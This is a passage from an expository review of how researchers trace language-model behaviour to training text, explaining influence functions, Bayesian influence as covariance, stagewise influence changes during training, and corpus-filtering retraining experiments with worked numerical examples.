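Merullo and colleagues cite several studies in which models did better on test items with common terms than on similar items with rare ones. Some would see this as a sign that models do not understand the task, since someone who understands addition can add unfamiliar numbers as well as familiar ones. Others would say that learning always takes examples, and that people also know common words and famous capitals better than obscure ones.

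The right reading depends on what the model has to learn. Nothing about France implies that its capital is called Paris, so every learner has to be told. If a model knows frequently mentioned capitals better than rarely mentioned ones, that isn't evidence that it misunderstands what a capital is. The linear form suggests that the model treats capitals as a group, because a rule estimated from eight countries works for others, but the rule can't produce the name of a capital that the model never learned.

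The rules of a sale are the same whatever the buyer's name, so a model that has understood sales should know who owns a car after a sale whether the buyer is called Bob or Thorfinn. If its accuracy fell steadily as the names became rarer, this would suggest that it had learned about sales between people with common names and not about sales in general. The drop could also have a less interesting cause, such as difficulty keeping track of a name split into several tokens. A researcher could check this by asking the model to repeat the names.

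More frequent examples don't always help, as the counts for "let alone" and similar phrases showed. When they do seem to help, the cause may be more varied contexts rather than repetition.

Counts are most informative when they are zero, as they were for Jin and Rinard's shortest robot programs. In a corpus of ordinary text, a search can show only that the exact words are missing, so a researcher would also have to look for paraphrases before treating a correct answer as evidence that the model had learned a general rule.

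## Tracing behaviour to training text by influence estimates and retraining

A search finds training text that resembles a model's output, but a model may have learned from text that looks different. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain the word "himself", yet it could help a model predict "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". To find such text, researchers estimate how the model would have differed if a sentence had counted slightly more or less in training. They can also change the corpus and retrain the model, which is more reliable but takes much more computation.

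### The influence function, term by term

Measuring what one sentence contributed would require removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results. Doing this for every sentence in a large corpus would take billions of training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model, without retraining.

Let ℓᵢ be the loss on training example i, which for a language model is its surprisal. Training lowers the sum of these losses, each with a multiplier βᵢ that is normally 1. The influence of example i on some behaviour φ is the rate at which φ changes as the multiplier rises:

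$$\text{IF}(i, φ) = \frac{\partial φ}{\partial β_i} = -\nabla φ(w^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

Here w* stands for the model's final weights. The terms are easiest to follow from right to left:

- ∇ℓᵢ(w*) is the gradient of the example's loss, or how much that loss would change with each of the model's weights.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Where it curves steeply, the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place and one example can hardly move them. The inverse, H⁻¹, therefore shrinks the example's effect in steep directions and enlarges it in flat ones.
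- ∇φ(w*) is how much the behaviour would change with each weight.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

In most studies, φ is the loss on a test sentence. A negative influence then means that the example helps, because counting it more would lower that loss. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

Suppose a model has a single weight w and two training examples, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)². The total loss is lowest at w = 2, where H is 2. If the test loss is ½(w − 4)², its gradient there is −2, and the second example's gradient is −1. The second example's influence is −(−2)(½)(−1) = −1, so it helps. By this estimate, removing it would raise the test loss by 1, from 2 to 3. Retraining without it gives w = 1 and a test loss of 4.5. The estimate correctly predicts a rise, but one that is too small, because it extrapolates from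 a tiny change and the removal takes away half the training data.

### Why the formula fails in mid-training

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and that a slightly different corpus would have exactly one minimum close by. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights give the same predictions. For example, if a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, 2 and 6 work as well as 3 and 4. The loss is flat along the curve joining such settings, so its curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse.

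The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. With a constant of 0.01, the inverse curvature in a flat direction is 100, and with 0.001 it is 1,000. The choice of constant is somewhat arbitrary, but it can determine which directions have the most weight in the estimate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite earlier work showing that damping also changes what the formula estimates, so that it no longer predicts the effect of leaving an example out.

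These problems are worse at a mid-training checkpoint, when the weights are still moving towards a minimum. The formula also ignores the order of the data, though what a model learns from a sentence may differ between step 1,000 and step 100,000.

### Influence as a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single model with a cloud of models around a checkpoint w*. A model in the cloud is more probable if its loss is low and its weights are close to the checkpoint's:

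$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i β_i\, \ell_i(w) - \tfrac{γ}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Big)$$

The number γ sets how strongly the checkpoint holds the cloud together. Influence is now the rate at which the average of φ over the cloud changes as βᵢ rises. Raising βᵢ makes models with a high loss on example i less probable, which contributes −E[φℓᵢ] to that rate, where E is the average over the cloud. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and rescaling them contributes E[φ]E[ℓᵢ]. Together these give

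$$\text{BIF}(i, φ) = -E[φ\,\ell_i] + E[φ]\,E[\ell_i] = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, φ)$$

The Bayesian influence is therefore the negative of the covariance between the example's loss and the behaviour. Suppose three models from the cloud have losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a training example and 2, 4 and 6 on a test sentence. The sample covariance is 2, so the influence is −2. The negative sign means that the example helps, because changes to the weights that lower its loss also lower the loss on the test sentence.

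To sample from the cloud, a program starts at the checkpoint and takes training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint, recording the losses as it goes. The method needs no Hessian and works at any checkpoint. Accurate sampling is difficult, though, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose settings such as γ, which are part of this method's definition of influence. Each new set of samples also requires running the model on every example of interest, so the method suits a few detailed comparisons better than a search of a whole corpus.

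In Pythia-2.8b, the method linked "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". These are selected examples, and words with similar meanings also occur in similar contexts, so the links suggest but don't establish that the model is sensitive to meaning. The covariance shows that the model's predictions of the two words in each pair depend on some of the same weights, but it doesn't show what those weights represent.

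### How a helpful example can become harmful

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the Bayesian version to study how influence changes during training. In their theory, a model learns in stages. At a transition, the cloud is divided between two kinds of solution, or phases, U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts:

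$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = \underbrace{π_U \text{Cov}_U + π_V \text{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{π_U π_V (μ_{i,U} - μ_{i,V})(μ_{j,U} - μ_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}$$

Each μ is the average loss on an example within one phase. Suppose the covariance is 0.1 within both phases, and that average loss is 2 higher in phase U than in phase V for the training example and 1 lower for the test sentence.

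| Probability of phase U | Within phases | Between phases | Total covariance | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 (helps) |
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.08 | 0.08 (harms) |
| 50% | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 (harms) |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.08 | 0.08 (harms) |
| 0% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 (helps) |

With equal probabilities, the total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × (−1) = −0.4. The example helps before and after the transition but does harm during it, because giving it more weight favours phase V, where the test sentence has a higher loss. Someone who measured influence only at the end of training would miss this harm.

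A real network in training has one set of weights and isn't divided between two phases. Lee and colleagues accept that the main gap in the theory is the link between their idealised learner and ordinary training, so they tested the theory's predictions by experiment.

In one experiment, a small two-layer network was trained to list 15 features for each of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While it was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog hindered its learning about the sparrow. This influence peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction.

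Retraining without the dog changed the losses on the other items in a similar pattern over time. Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier.

This is good evidence that the timing of an example matters, at least in a network this small. The close match between the estimates and the retraining is less impressive, because Lee and colleagues chose the sampling settings for which the two agreed best. The damped classical formula also showed the changes over time, so the Bayesian version may not be needed to detect them. The experiment is about a hierarchy of concepts, but the network received each item's features directly, whereas a language model would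 have to work out from text that sparrows and dogs are both animals.

The results for language models concern structural tokens, not meaning. In Pythia's 14-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues measured the influence between groups of tokens such as brackets, word endings and repeated sequences. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training and a harmful one later. The mutual influence of repeated sequences began to strengthen around step 128 and peaked around step 30,000.

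They then trained a model with 3 million weights and counted tokens in repeated sequences four times as heavily for 500 steps. When the extra weighting came very early, the part of the network that continues such sequences formed later or not at all. When it began at step 4,000 or 5,000, that part formed sooner. The influence estimates from an ordinary run fitted this pattern. All the runs used the same starting weights and data order, so the exact timing may differ with another seed.

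The same approach could connect an emergence point to particular training text. For "let alone", a researcher could measure how much sentences with the phrase influence the choice between "easier" and "harder" at each Pythia-12b checkpoint. If that influence peaked just before the score on meaning rose, those sentences would be the ones to remove in a retraining experiment.

### How far to trust the estimates

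Grosse and colleagues made the first influence estimates for large models in 2023, using EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's group found that the scores mostly reflected surface features of the text and not its meaning, though the most influential text seemed to be more abstractly related to the model's output in larger models.

In 2025, Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and argued that procedural knowledge in the training text drives reasoning. For only 30 to 55% of factual questions did the 500 most influential documents include text supporting the answer. Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, was worse than BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, at finding text that states a fact.

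These results could mean that the estimates are wrong, or that the models learned the facts partly from text that doesn't state them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to judge an attribution method. The first tests whether the method predicts how models behave after retraining on random parts of the corpus, and the second tests whether it ranks known supporting examples first. If models often learn from indirect evidence, a method could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

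*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) lists earlier studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the estimates against text whose effect they had checked by retraining. They trained one model with sentences that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and another with all such sentences they could find removed. For the test items that only the first model got right, they looked at which training sentences had the most estimated influence. The models used GPT-2's design and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. The table gives the share of the ten most influential sentences that had the property, for the best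 of three methods and the largest amount of text.

| Property | Example of a test pair | Share with the property |
|---|---|---|
| quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | up to 86% |
| word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | up to 30% |
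| facts, general corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | up to 35% |
| facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | up to 26% |

BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, presumably because it only had to match words like "himself". It equalled the best influence method on word order and did worse on the rest.

Most of the other influential sentences for the grammatical properties were still relevant in some way, like the one about the boy's knee. The results for facts are less reassuring. With the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and only 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to a step in the calculation that gives a single name more weight in very short text. A researcher who saw only the ranking could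 easily mistake this effect of the calculation for evidence about how models learn geography.

### Removing text and training again

Retraining on an altered corpus avoids these approximations. In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove every sentence with a certain construction, train a model from scratch and test it on that construction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that this lowered accuracy only slightly for a wide range of constructions from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The models can't have memorised those constructions, so they must have generalised from other sentences.

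Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald found the same for a rare construction, "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), they report that models trained on modest amounts of text learned it even when the corpus contained no true example. Related constructions such as "a few days", which also puts "a" before a plural, made this possible.

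Other results are less clear. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training text. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, models learned from direct evidence, such as an invented word followed by "loves herself", but not when other words separated the two. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) finds no consistent effect of removing direct evidence, and models did better without it on some tests. Filters can also miss examples, so a model that succeeds after filtering may still have seen some direct evidence.

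These experiments suggest that indirect evidence exists but, apart from Misra and Mahowald's, do little to identify it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find it and retraining to check the result. They trained models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the direct examples and took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained without those sentences, using the same starting weights and the same order for the rest.

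Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and all five sets of starting weights. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on the others.

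For five phenomena with enough direct examples, Dai and colleagues also tried removing 60,000 of those examples instead of the indirect evidence, and this did less damage. Many other direct examples remained in the corpus, so the result doesn't show that direct examples are useless. It does show that searching for the construction itself can miss much of the text that matters.

The influential sentences often contained part of the construction. For a test of which noun "themselves" refers to, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause that the filter targeted.

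These are the best results so far for using influence functions to find the text a language model learned from, but they have two weaknesses. The test sentences come from the same templates as the sentences used to select the text, so the removals may partly have changed the models' preferences about those templates. The largest losses were also mostly on phenomena on which the models had scored poorly before the removals, such as one with a score of 55%.

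Removing facts is harder than removing constructions. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact and, for less common names, also sentences that named just one. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The retrained model failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts the original model got right, but it got about 160 others right. Some of these gains came from removing a competing answer. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, the model could correctly choose "Prague" as the Czech capital. Other gains may be due to chance, since the two models were trained on their text in different orders and there was only one run of each.

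*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also finds that removing sentences that mention both parts of a fact isn't enough. A stricter filter lowered recall, while removing a similar amount of other text hardly changed it. Removal experiments need this kind of control because a smaller corpus could lower a model's scores by itself.

### Removing evidence for meaning

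Most removal experiments concern grammar or facts, but a few come closer to meaning. Words like "anymore" and "ever" usually need a negative or something with a similar effect, and many linguists explain this partly by what the rest of the sentence means. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered sentences that used such words correctly out of their largest corpus, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the filter also removed most of the model's chances to learn the words, so the drop doesn't show that the model had lost an understanding of negation.

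Padovani and colleagues altered the evidence for the meanings of verbs. They shuffled one version of their corpus, keeping the words that occur with each verb but not the word order. In another version, they kept the order but replaced the nouns, adjectives, adverbs and other verbs around the main verb with random words of the same type and similar frequency. For example, "You can sit on the stool" might become "You can sit on the cloud".

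For all four kinds of text, shuffling lowered accuracy on verb meaning more than replacing words did. Padovani and colleagues conclude that models rely more on syntax than on neighbouring words to learn what verbs mean. An earlier study by Zhu and colleagues found the same for speech to children.

However, shuffling affects nearly every sentence, while the replacements changed only 10.3% of the words in speech to children and 26.3% in Wikipedia. Accuracy fell further where more words changed. Models trained on shuffled text were also tested on an unfamiliar word order, which could lower their scores even if they had learned the verbs equally well. A fairer comparison would shuffle only some of the words, so that both changes affected the same share of the text.

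*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) tests whether a language model has learned relations such as "a parrot is a bird" from text. The researchers train a connection between images and the language model, leaving out some or all of the labels that identify parrots as birds. If the combined system still recognises parrots as birds, the language model must have supplied the relation. The experiment doesn't vary the language model's training text, so it can't show which sentences taught the relation.

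No one appears to have removed from training data the evidence for an entailment or for the scale that "let alone" implies. Deleting every sentence with "let alone" would prove little, since no model can learn a phrase it never encounters. Keeping the phrase and removing text about the sizes and weights of things would be more informative. Scivetti and colleagues found that Pythia-12b's scores on the phrase's meaning improved alongside its knowledge of physical relations. If a model trained without that text learned the phrase's form on time but its meaning late or not at all, that would be causal evidence for the connection. The filter would have to be very broad, because any mention of someone lifting a box gives some information about weight.

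### Cost and model size

Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their 15 phenomena, and the training took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Sindlinger and colleagues did one run per setting and used 1,730 hours in total, including failed runs.

As models grow, this kind of experiment soon takes more computing than most researchers have. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. For Pythia-12b and its 300 billion tokens, that is about 2 × 10²² operations, or about 15,000 hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A single retraining would take more than twice as much computing as all of Dai and colleagues' models, and the experiment would also need at least one control run. The 400-million-weight Ettin model, which also learned the meaning of "let alone", would take only about 670 hours to train on 400 billion tokens, if that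 is enough text for it to learn the meaning.

Retraining from a checkpoint instead of from scratch would save computing time, but the model would already have been trained on some of the text in question. That may not matter if the aim is to find out what the model learned in a particular period, as in Lee and colleagues' timed removals. Such an experiment is possible with Pythia, whose data order is public, for a skill that emerges late in training.

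It is uncertain how well findings from small models apply to large ones. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khaddaj and colleagues, which found that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who found that the most influential text shares fewer words with the test sentence in larger models. Researchers studying a small model might therefore correctly identify which broad kinds of text matter in a large one but misjudge how closely that text has to resemble the test sentence.
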